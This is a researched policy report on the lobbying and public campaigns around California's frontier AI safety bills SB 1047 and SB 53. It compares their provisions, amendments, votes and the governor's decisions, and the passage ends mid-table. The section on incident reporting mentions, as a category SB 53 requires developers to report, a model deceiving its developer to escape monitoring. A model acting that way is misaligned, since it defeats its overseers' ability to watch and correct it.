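# Inside and outside pressure on California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

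## The two bills and the ways people tried to influence them

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Both bills dealt with the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and both set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced both bills and carried them through the legislature. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

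Part of the answer is that SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. But someone had to decide what to leave out, and many people had tried to influence that decision, including lobbyists, advocacy groups, members of Congress, actors, and both managers and staff at the frontier developers, the companies that train frontier AI models.

Some people used inside pressure, meaning influence through private access, such as meetings, paid lobbying, help with drafting, negotiation over wording, or a call from a political ally. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) gives a glimpse of this when Wiener thanks Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Outside pressure is influence through public action, such as open letters, press campaigns, petitions, phone drives, celebrity appeals and published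 polls. For example, more than 120 Hollywood celebrities signed a public statement supporting SB 1047.

Some participants do not fit neatly into either the inside or the outside category. In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked the companies for more openness about risks. An open letter is a form of outside pressure, but this one carried weight because its signers had worked inside the laboratories. The staff analysis of SB 1047 for members of a key committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), opens with three paragraphs from the letter, although the signers addressed their demands to companies, not legislators. AI companies also use both kinds of pressure. They lobby legislators in private and then publish their letters, so the same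 document is both an offer to the bill's author and a statement to the press. It therefore makes more sense to classify acts than actors, with a company's meeting with a senator counted as inside pressure and its published letter as at least partly outside pressure.

### How a bill becomes law in California

According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, the idea for a bill can come from a variety of sources. Often it comes from a sponsor, an outside group that proposes a bill, helps draft it and campaigns for it. Sponsors therefore have private access to lawmakers before the bill is written. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The sponsors of SB 53 were Economic Security California Action, the Secure AI Project and Encode Justice, which had by then shortened its name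 to Encode.

A new bill goes to policy committees, which hold public hearings. Their staff write an analysis and list the organisations that have registered support or opposition. An organisation can also register "support if amended", promising to back the bill if specific changes are made, which makes its public position a bargaining tool. Committees bargain too, and the June 2024 analysis of SB 1047 lists subjects on which Wiener had committed to further amendments, including enforcement and whistleblower protection.

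The registered positions are a poor guide to who mattered. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists 48 supporters, including the California Democratic Party, the state labour federation and the University of California, against eight opponents, nearly all of them business associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Neither list includes a frontier developer, though the bill would regulate these companies. They could leave formal opposition to their trade associations and make their own case through other channels.

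Bills that cost the state money then go to an appropriations committee in each house, which usually places them on a "suspense file" and decides on a large batch at one hearing. Members and staff settle most of these decisions beforehand, in private. SB 1047 and SB 53 each went through this process twice, and all four times the committee advanced the bill "as amended". The public log records the vote and that the bill was amended, but gives no reasons.

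After one house passes a bill, the other sends it through its own committees. The California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made* notes that bills typically change again at this stage, and the first house must then vote on whether to accept the new text, a step called concurrence. SB 1047 went through 12 versions and was last amended six days before the Assembly voted. SB 53's most important changes came late. In July 2025 the Assembly analysis by Bennett (2025), *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, still had the subject line "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", CalCompute being a planned public computing cluster. Assembly amendments added the duty to publish safety plans, and the last of these amendments came on 5 September, a week before the Assembly voted. Senators therefore passed a narrower bill in May and voted on the final text only once, at concurrence.

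Then the bill goes to the governor. Article IV of the state constitution, as given in Justia's *California Constitution*, usually allows him 12 days to act. For bills that arrive at the end of a session, he has until 30 September in even-numbered years and until 30 days after the recess begins in odd-numbered years. If he does nothing, the bill becomes law. SB 1047 reached Newsom on 9 September 2024, and he vetoed it one day before the deadline. SB 53 reached him on 23 September 2025, and he signed it six days later, two weeks before the deadline.

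The governor can cut individual items of spending, but he cannot otherwise edit a bill. An open letter in September could therefore only urge him to sign or veto it, whereas a negotiator in August could still get a clause removed. The governor's staff can make his wishes known while the text is still open to changes, and Wiener's thanks suggest that they did so with SB 53.

The legislature has 60 days to override a veto, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. An override needs two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 1047 had passed with 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, six short. Even a larger majority would probably have made no difference. Newsom vetoed 189 bills in 2024, nearly all of which had passed with more than two-thirds of the vote (CalMatters 2024), and legislators overrode none. The political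 scientist Dan Schnur told CalMatters that this was due to party loyalty and self-protection, since a governor who has been overridden tends to veto more of the legislators' bills. Sources disagree on when an override last succeeded. According to Micheli's *Data on California Veto Overrides* (2024), the legislature last overrode the veto of a whole bill in July 1979, and it restored one spending item in February 1980. The log for SB 1047 ends with "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". In practice the governor made the final decision on both bills, and in September everyone trying to influence them focused on him.

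### What each bill required

The table compares the version of SB 1047 sent to Newsom (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) with the version of SB 53 he signed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers whose model takes more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train; also those who spend over $10 million on large-scale further training of such a model | Developers whose model takes more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
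| Safety plan | Written protocol before training starts; duty of reasonable care; no release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Published framework that describes the company's own approach, which it must then follow |
| Third-party audit | Yearly from 2026 | None; the framework describes how the company uses outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down the model promptly and fully, before training starts | No such duty |
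| Liability and penalties | Suits by the Attorney General; fines depend on harm | Up to $1 million per violation, through the Attorney General |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff of developers and their contractors | Protection for covered employees; large developers must run an anonymous internal channel |
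| Public computing cluster | Plan for CalCompute by 2026, if funded | Plan for CalCompute by 2027, if funded |

SB 1047 would have regulated conduct by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It would also have set up a Board of Frontier Models to help update the rules. SB 53 mostly regulates disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident. But the developer chooses what the plan commits it to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor".

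SB 53 defines reportable incidents much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whenever the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, such a theft counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Developers therefore don't have to report most near misses. One exception is when a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

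The comparison is less one-sided on fines. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the bill's final text as allowing fines for a failure of care only if it caused or enabled critical harm, and leaving all other cases to court orders. SB 53's fines are small for companies of this size, but the state can seek them for a false statement or a breach of the company's own framework, even if no disaster has occurred.

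### Dates and votes

The dates and counts below come from the legislature's log of actions, which FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and LegiScan's *CA SB53* reproduce.

| Step | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 7 February 2024 | 7 January 2025 |
| Senate passage | 21 May 2024, 32–1 | 28 May 2025, 37–0 |
| Last amendment | 22 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 |
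| Assembly passage | 28 August 2024, 48–16 | 12 September 2025, 59–7 |
| Senate concurrence | 29 August 2024, 30–9 | 13 September 2025, 29–8 |
| Arrival at the governor's office | 9 September 2024 | 23 September 2025 |
| Decision | 29 September 2024, veto | 29 September 2025, signature |

Two sources give lower vote counts than the final ones. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the Assembly's vote on SB 1047 as 41–9, and 41 is exactly the majority a bill needs in the Assembly. Senate analysts gave the vote on SB 53 as 45–7 and noted that the roll call was not yet available. These were probably early counts, since Assembly members may add their votes later the same day.

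The final Senate votes on the two bills were almost identical, but opposition in the Assembly fell from 16 votes on SB 1047 to 7 on SB 53. This does not necessarily mean that members changed their minds, because the November 2024 election had replaced some of them.

### How to tell what worked

Claims about influence rest on inference, because nobody can observe a letter changing a vote. The order of events is useful mainly for ruling out explanations, since a campaign that started after the last amendment cannot have shaped the text. Changes to the text are better evidence. If a company asks in writing for the removal of a clause and the clause is gone a few weeks later, the request probably helped, although someone else may have wanted the same thing, or the bill's author may have planned to drop it anyway. Participants can explain their motives, but lobbyists and advocates gain from claiming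 credit, and a governor gains from presenting a decision as his own judgement. Comparing the two bills is difficult because almost everything changed between them. By September 2025, SB 53 was narrower than SB 1047 had been, the expert working group that Newsom announced with his veto had reported, the Assembly had new members, and the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Any one of these changes might explain the signature. The two cases are also not independent, since the people who lost in 2024 wrote SB 53 with the veto in mind. The signature also needs less explanation than the veto, because Newsom signed most bills that reached him in 2025, 794 of 917 by the count in *Some stats on 2025 gubernatorial bill actions* (Micheli, 2025). Evidence about particular clauses in particular weeks is therefore more useful than the contrast between one veto and one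 signature.

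## September 2023 to August 2024: advocates write a bill and the industry organises against it

Wiener's interest in AI safety grew out of private conversations. In 2023 he went to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, founders and activists discussed the technology, according to a New York Times report quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The blogger adds that his former girlfriend once explained AI risk to a state senator and heard months later that the senator had taken it seriously. The blogger supported the bill and drew mostly on anonymous sources on the same side, so his account is more reliable on what supporters did than on their opponents' motives.

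In September 2023 Wiener introduced SB 294, an "intent bill", which states what the legislature means to do and lets legislators collect reactions before the full text is written. Wiener's office set out the plan in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to test them for safety risks and tell the state how they would respond to any they found, and would face strong liability for foreseeable damage. A reviewing body could carry out audits. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

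Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and its founder, Paul Christiano, endorsed the plan in the press release. Wiener also approached the industry. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, written to two of his critics in July 2024, Wiener (2024) recalled that the startup incubator Y Combinator was among the first organisations he contacted in 2023, and complained that it had still not sent him a detailed proposal. If he is right, the incubator had private access to the bill's author for months and made little use of it before turning to a public campaign.

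Wiener introduced the AI proposal as a new bill, SB 1047, on 7 February 2024, rather than advancing it through SB 294. By July 2024, the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) listed SB 294 as a measure on health coverage.

### What the sponsors contributed

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of a research nonprofit founded by AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Astral Codex Ten guesses that the centre contributed technical expertise, and says that Hendrycks, who also advised Elon Musk's xAI on safety, probably helped win Musk's later endorsement. Encode Justice, founded by a group of teenagers, brought a network of young activists and, towards the end, recruited more than a hundred actors. According to the same account, Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit that wants the gains from AI to be widely shared, came up with CalCompute, and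 "someone made some kind of deal" to put both wish lists into one bill. Any such deal must have come early, because CalCompute was already in the SB 294 outline. Wiener's office said there that CalCompute built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud.

The cluster gave people who weren't especially worried about AI catastrophes a reason to back the bill. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the founder of a San Francisco computing company praised the bill for supporting academic research and startups. Wiener's office had also collected endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, and from a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defence. The supporters had therefore begun building outside pressure before anyone outside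 their circle had read the text.

It is harder to establish who wrote which clause. Wiener heard from others besides the sponsors. KQED reported that European Union officials visited him and the legislators behind two other AI bills to bring California's rules closer to the EU's AI Act. On 20 May 2024, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that he had rejected automatic liability for damage, state licences for frontier models and a right for any member of the public to sue, all of which he said "major voices in the AI space" had promoted.

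The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, describes an early version of the bill. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone to cause mass casualties. If so, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to adopt a list of safeguards, including the ability to shut the model down. Much of the later dispute stemmed from the certification and shutdown requirements.

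### Why the Senate passed the bill 32–1

Some groups opposed the bill from the start. Within two weeks of its introduction, the think tank ITIF complained in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that the bill also covered models of "similar general capability" without defining the phrase. In April CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called the requirements confusing and infeasible and argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The Judiciary Committee staff's analysis showed a divided industry. It listed the trade group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations as opponents, but also recorded support from "a host of tech companies and labor organizations".

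The opponents who later became the loudest were slow to notice the bill. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported in June that groups representing the largest technology companies had opposed it since February, while startups had become vocal only in the previous month. Even Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter that she had not expected the bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

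A yes vote in May also committed senators to little, because the Assembly still had to take up the bill and Wiener was promising further changes. He had already amended it five times in the Senate, according to FastDemocracy's list of versions. In a letter of 20 May, the day before the vote, he told critics that they had more than three months left to suggest amendments. The 32–1 result therefore shows that senators were willing to let the bill continue, but it is weak evidence that they had accepted its details.

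The May letter is also a rare example of outside pressure visibly turning into inside pressure. Wiener wrote that since the "uptick of attention online" he had met people from startups, universities and the open-source community (developers who publish their software or models for others to use and modify), and that he was considering changes to the definition of a covered model. By 1 July the bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train, a figure that in February had been only his office's estimate of what 10^26 operations would cost. The critics probably had some effect, because the amendment came after their posts and the meetings, and it addressed the subject of the posts. But Wiener had said from the first day that he did not mean to cover startups, so he may have been willing to add the condition anyway.

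### The opposition goes public

After the Senate vote, the online vitriol "exploded", according to the POLITICO newsletter *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). In June, Chamber of Progress started an online petition. Y Combinator organised a letter from startup founders to the chairs of the two Assembly committees that handled the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large venture capital firm, launched stopsb1047.com, which gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

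Wiener answered the two firms point by point on 1 July. He told Fortune (2024) that the fight resembled the Jets against the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*, and that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". White and Korte's POLITICO article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) describes a Y Combinator event later in July where founders grilled him and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, made a surprise appearance to attack the bill. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener a 14-page legal reply. It was one of many letters, op-eds and white papers that week, which Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) catalogued.

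### Could developers go to jail?

The most contested claim came from Y Combinator's letter, which warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse of their software (quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento*, 2024). The founders reasoned that a developer who swore in the certificate that a model was safe would have committed perjury if someone then misused it.

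Wiener called this categorically false. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong prediction or an honest mistake is not perjury. Under the version before the Senate in April, a developer that had wrongly but in good faith judged its model safe still complied with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

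Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer then conceded most of the argument. He accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, and specified that California law requires willfulness and knowledge of the facts. He still objected that company officers would have to swear to estimates of how large a harm might be and how likely their precautions were to fail, without knowing in advance how a prosecutor would regard an omission. He argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates long and uninformative, and that small companies would pay the most for the advice.

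That is a reasonable objection to sworn risk estimates, but the sentence in Y Combinator's letter was still wrong about what perjury is. The sentence worked as publicity, though. Wiener had to deny the prison claim in both of his public letters, to readers who mostly ran companies the bill did not cover.

### Startups, liability and open source

Wiener's main reply to the startups was that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called this condition "largely meaningless" because several companies it had invested in had raised more than that. But a company can raise $100 million without spending that much on one model, and a company that can spend that much on one model is a startup only in a loose sense.

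The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. The firm weakened its argument by counting three existing models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, as above that threshold. They had used that much computing in their entire training, but the clause counted only the computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. The lack of a minimum cost was still a real gap, which the final text fixed.

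Andreessen Horowitz also warned that the computing used to train models was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold would soon cover many companies. The cost condition addresses most of this concern, because the bill would no longer cover a model that became cheap to train, even if training it took more than 10^26 operations. The condition does less to address the firm's other concern, that the Frontier Model Division could change the definition from 2027 with few limits on its discretion.

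Both sides overstated their case on liability. Wiener argued that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer for negligence, and that the bill added only lawsuits by the Attorney General after a catastrophe. Yet his May letter said the Attorney General could also act before any harm occurred, against a company that posed an imminent threat. Andreessen Horowitz replied that developers' contracts with their users generally rule out negligence claims, but the court decision it cited concerns purely financial losses between parties to a contract, not the deaths of strangers in a biological attack. Still, the bill's audits, yearly reviews and penalties of 10 to 30 per cent of a model's computing cost were new burdens for the companies it covered.

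Investors added that such burdens would favour the largest companies, which have "armies of lawyers", over everyone else. Some opponents went further and called the whole bill a scheme by the big AI companies to shut out competitors. Astral Codex Ten replied that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Their opposition rebuts the claim of a scheme, but it doesn't settle whether the bill would burden smaller companies more, since a large company can oppose a rule that hurts its smaller rivals even more.

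The most serious disagreement was about open source. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whom Newsom later asked to advise the state on AI, argued in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source AI community, according to a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can switch off every copy. The same passage notes that Li had founded a billion-dollar startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. Readers of her op-ed should have been told about this financial interest, but it does not make her argument wrong.

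Wiener replied that the shutdown duty covered only models still in the developer's control, and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz thought the amended words about control applied to modified versions of a model and not to the original. Another amendment could settle that drafting dispute. A harder problem was that the April version required a developer to take reasonable steps to prevent other people from causing catastrophes with modified copies of its model, since a developer that has given its model away can take few such steps. Wiener promised to protect open release "in the vast majority of cases", but conceded that a developer who found an extremely dangerous capability in a model would have to install safeguards before releasing it. Rewording the bill would not have satisfied those who thought that even the most capable models should be free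 to download, because they objected to the restriction itself.

Meta had a direct stake in the bill because it published the weights of its Llama models. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly asked whether SB 1047 would end the Californian technology industry, as Lovely (2024) reported in The Nation. Google and Meta objected that the testing and enforcement rules would slow companies down and discourage them from sharing code, according to KQED. Supporters usually replied that the large developers had already promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, so a company that meant to keep its promise had little to fear from a law that repeated it. The companies could answer that a promise carries no penalties and leaves them free to decide what counts as adequate testing, a freedom Wiener wanted to reduce.

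Some critics thought the bill aimed at the wrong harms. Alex Hanna, head of research at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research, told KQED that legislators had concentrated on existential risk and neglected discrimination. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. Wiener defended the focus on a few catastrophic risks in his May letter as a way to keep the rules light, an argument unlikely to persuade Hanna.

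The two sides also disputed whether companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener said that moving to Austin or Miami would not help, because the law would apply to anyone doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the text contained no such condition and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders, so companies could escape by moving. In the same letter, the firm argued that the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on commerce between states. A lawyer can argue both points, but the first weakens the second, because the more easily companies could avoid the bill by relocating, the less it would burden business elsewhere. The firm's best evidence was that Apple and Meta had recently held back some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. Withholding a product is much easier than moving a company, and it would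 have harmed Californians.

### OpenAI's case for federal rules

On 21 August 2024, only a week before the Assembly vote, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. In it, OpenAI (2024) thanked Wiener's staff for months of discussion and supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued that regulating them was the federal government's job.

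Kwon wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, and that the expertise on them is in federal bodies such as the National Security Council and the new U.S. AI Safety Institute. If states competed for the same few specialists, he argued, everyone would have less expertise to draw on. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, while a single national policy would help the United States stay ahead of China. In his view, states could still legislate on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes or bias in hiring.

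The first part has some force, because California's Attorney General has no laboratory for testing whether a model can help to design a pathogen. But Kwon wrote little in the letter about what the federal government would do instead. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He described one as giving the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another as widening access to research computing, and the third as paying for AI education. His descriptions included no safety duties for developers. The other federal measures in the letter were an executive order, international declarations and the companies' voluntary commitments. Wiener had said in May that he would be happy to see binding federal legislation, which would probably override his bill, but he saw no reason to wait for it while Congress did nothing.

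Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's response that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This is a little unfair, because Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board. But he asked for no amendment, so his letter cannot have been an opening bid. Anthropic, another frontier developer, had sent Wiener a list of changes that summer and got many of them. Kwon sent copies of his letter to the leader of the Senate, the members of the Assembly and Governor Newsom, which suggests that it had a purpose other than negotiation.

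### What the lobbying figures show

The companies also lobbied in private. White and Korte report that opponents hired "blue-chip lobbying firms", some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. They give neither names nor fees, so their account shows that opponents bought access but not how much that access helped them. KQED reported that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in the spring of 2024.

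Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the legislature, the governor's office and state agencies from January to June 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*. This is the best-known lobbying figure, but it covers SB 1047 and dozens of other measures. California requires companies that employ lobbyists to report their total payments and the bills they tried to influence, but not how much they spent on each bill. The filings would look the same whether the two companies spent most of the money on SB 1047 or spread it evenly over 40 measures, which would put about $20,000 toward SB 1047.

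The money also had to cover other bills. Google and Meta faced one that would have made them pay news outlets for their content, which ended in a deal worth about $250 million over five years from Google and the state. They were also lobbying against AB 2930, a bill on discrimination by AI systems. The total covers spending only through June, when the campaign against SB 1047 was just becoming public. It leaves out spending by Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and OpenAI, as well as websites, petitions and op-eds, which may have cost little and reached far more people.

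### Why the bill still passed, and who the campaign was for

The campaign against the bill may have moved some votes. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine in August, far too few to stop the bill, even though Wiener had softened the text in the meantime.

The fate of AB 2930 suggests one reason. That bill would have covered any company that used AI for important decisions about people, and nearly 100 companies opposed it, including the insurer Blue Shield, the drug company Pfizer and the dating app Bumble. The Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed it to employment, and its author then withdrew it. SB 1047 applied to a handful of AI developers, so insurers and drug companies had little reason to oppose it. The narrow scope that Wiener kept advertising to startups probably protected the bill in committee as well. Scope cannot be the whole explanation, since AB 3211,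 a bill on labelling AI-generated content, died in the Senate even though OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe supported it.

The opponents also gave legislators little to bargain over, while Wiener could point to ten rounds of amendments. According to Wiener, neither Y Combinator nor Andreessen Horowitz had sent him a detailed alternative by July. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to Assembly members on 23 August, the chamber and its allies said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill.

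The bill's opponents may have been trying to persuade Governor Newsom all along. In June the campaign still looked like an attempt to win in the legislature, with Y Combinator writing to committee chairs and Andreessen Horowitz supplying letters to local representatives. But the opponents had reason to think about Newsom early. When a reporter asked him about the bill in May, he replied that lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against the danger of overdoing it. White and Korte write that critics put more of their hopes in him with each vote they lost. Some of the arguments also suited a governor, who has to propose a balanced budget every year, better than a legislator. One opposition text that Geek News Central quoted in June warned that even a few departing startups could damage the state's finances, because California depends heavily on taxing capital gains.

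By late August several opponents were appealing to the governor without waiting for the legislature to finish with the bill. On 22 August, six days before the Assembly voted, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked him to veto the bill if it passed (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Chamber of Progress and seven other groups, including the Bay Area Council and NetChoice, also wrote to him (Chamber of Progress, *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*). The National Venture Capital Association asked him for a veto on 12 September, three days after the bill reached his desk (NVCA, 2024).

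## August 2024: the amendments and whether they won support

Wiener had rewritten much of SB 1047 by the time the business groups asked Newsom to veto it. The Assembly Appropriations Committee advanced the bill on 15 August with a long list of changes. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the revised text to 19 August and a further revision to 22 August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) gave 20 August as the date of the Assembly vote, which would have left members a day to read the new version, but they ended up having a little over a week.

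Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the changes and gives reasons for them. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares the bill's text of 3 July with the final text.

| Subject | Old rule (July) | New rule (August) | Who had asked | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division reviews certificates and updates the thresholds | No division; the existing Government Operations Agency updates the thresholds, issues guidance and regulates auditors | Anthropic; Andreessen Horowitz had attacked the division's discretion | The specialist office goes, but several of its powers survive |
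| Yearly certificate | A senior officer certifies compliance under penalty of perjury | A senior officer signs a statement of compliance | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz, Anthropic | The claim about jail for perjury loses its basis |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | Anthropic criticised the old standard | Courts judge what the developer did, by a test they know from negligence cases |
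| Attorney General | Fines possible even if a violation harms nobody | Fines only after actual harm or for an imminent threat; court orders possible earlier | Anthropic; Assembly committee staff also wanted changes to enforcement | A careless but lucky developer faces an order, not a fine |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down the model, and any modified copies the developer controls | Ability to shut down only models and copies the developer controls | Open-source developers, Andreessen Horowitz | No duty to switch off copies that others have downloaded |
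| Fine-tuning | Duties start at 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost | Duties start at 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Andreessen Horowitz objected; Anthropic proposed a figure | Cheap fine-tuning never creates duties |
| Safety plan | Developer files it with the division | Developer publishes a redacted copy; the Attorney General can see the rest | Anthropic | The public can read the plan |
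| Tests | Developer names specific tests before training | Developer records specific tests before release | Anthropic | Developer can revise its tests as it learns more |
| Prices | Uniform public prices for computing and models | No such rule | Anthropic, startups, larger companies | Companies can still give discounts |
| Audits | Yearly from 2028, with guidance for auditors | Yearly from 2026, with binding rules for auditors | Unclear | Stricter and earlier |

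Some smaller changes also made the bill stricter. The July text excused harm caused by information that was already public. The August text excused it only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the information, so it no longer excused harm from a model that turned obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon. The amendments also let the Attorney General seek penalties from auditors who knowingly misreported.

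Other changes helped developers. They would be responsible only for harms they had caused or "materially enabled", which excluded harms that attackers could have caused just as easily without the model. Contractors could use the developer's internal whistleblower channel instead of setting up their own. The bill still banned the release of dangerous models, but the ban now covered models that posed an unreasonable risk that they "will" cause critical harm, instead of "can" as in the July text. Wiener also moved CalCompute to the University of California and enlarged the Board of Frontier Models from five members to nine, with seats for experts on weapons, infrastructure security and AI safety.

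### What "reasonable care" and the limit on lawsuits meant

Under the "reasonable assurance" standard, a developer needed a plan that, if followed, would give reasonable assurance that its model posed no unreasonable risk. The July text specified that this did not mean certainty, but no one could say how much less would be enough. The final text instead required "reasonable care", which concerns the developer's conduct rather than results, and listed four considerations for judging it: the quality of the safety plan, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers would have raised the standard as the industry improved, but it could also have protected a developer whose rivals were just as lax. The text therefore made all four considerations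 "relevant but not conclusive".

Removing the perjury penalty had less legal effect than the press coverage suggested. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, the new statements did not have the same legal weight as the old certificates. But Calvin pointed out that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency still applied. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to making officers swear to estimates of how much harm a model might do and how likely their precautions were to fail. Officers still had to make and sign these estimates, but no longer had to swear to them.

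The final text of SB 1047 still let the Attorney General seek fines for a violation that caused any death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Press reports exaggerated the limit on the Attorney General. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Zvi was also wrong to read the text as requiring a critical harm.

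Court orders may even have become easier to obtain. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) summarized the June text as allowing orders only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text had no such condition. Calvin called the change a simplification, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

The shutdown amendment settled Wiener's drafting dispute with Andreessen Horowitz by adding "controlled by a developer" after the mentions of both the original model and the modified copies. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

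### Two startups

Both before and after the amendment that added the $10 million threshold, a fine-tuning run had to reach 3 × 10^25 operations to be covered. A startup that spent $4 million on computing to fine-tune a covered model may therefore have been exempt already, and one that spent $12 million may have been exempt even after the amendment.

Wiener's office had estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $100 million, or $1 million for every 10^24. At that price, the $4 million run uses 4 × 10^24 operations and the $12 million run 1.2 × 10^25. A run would have to cost about $30 million to reach the threshold, so neither startup had any developer duties under either version.

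The $10 million threshold starts to matter when computing gets cheaper. If computing cost a tenth as much, the two runs would use 4 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and both would exceed the compute threshold.

| Price of computing | Startup | Owed before the threshold | Owed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million per 10^26 operations | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing |
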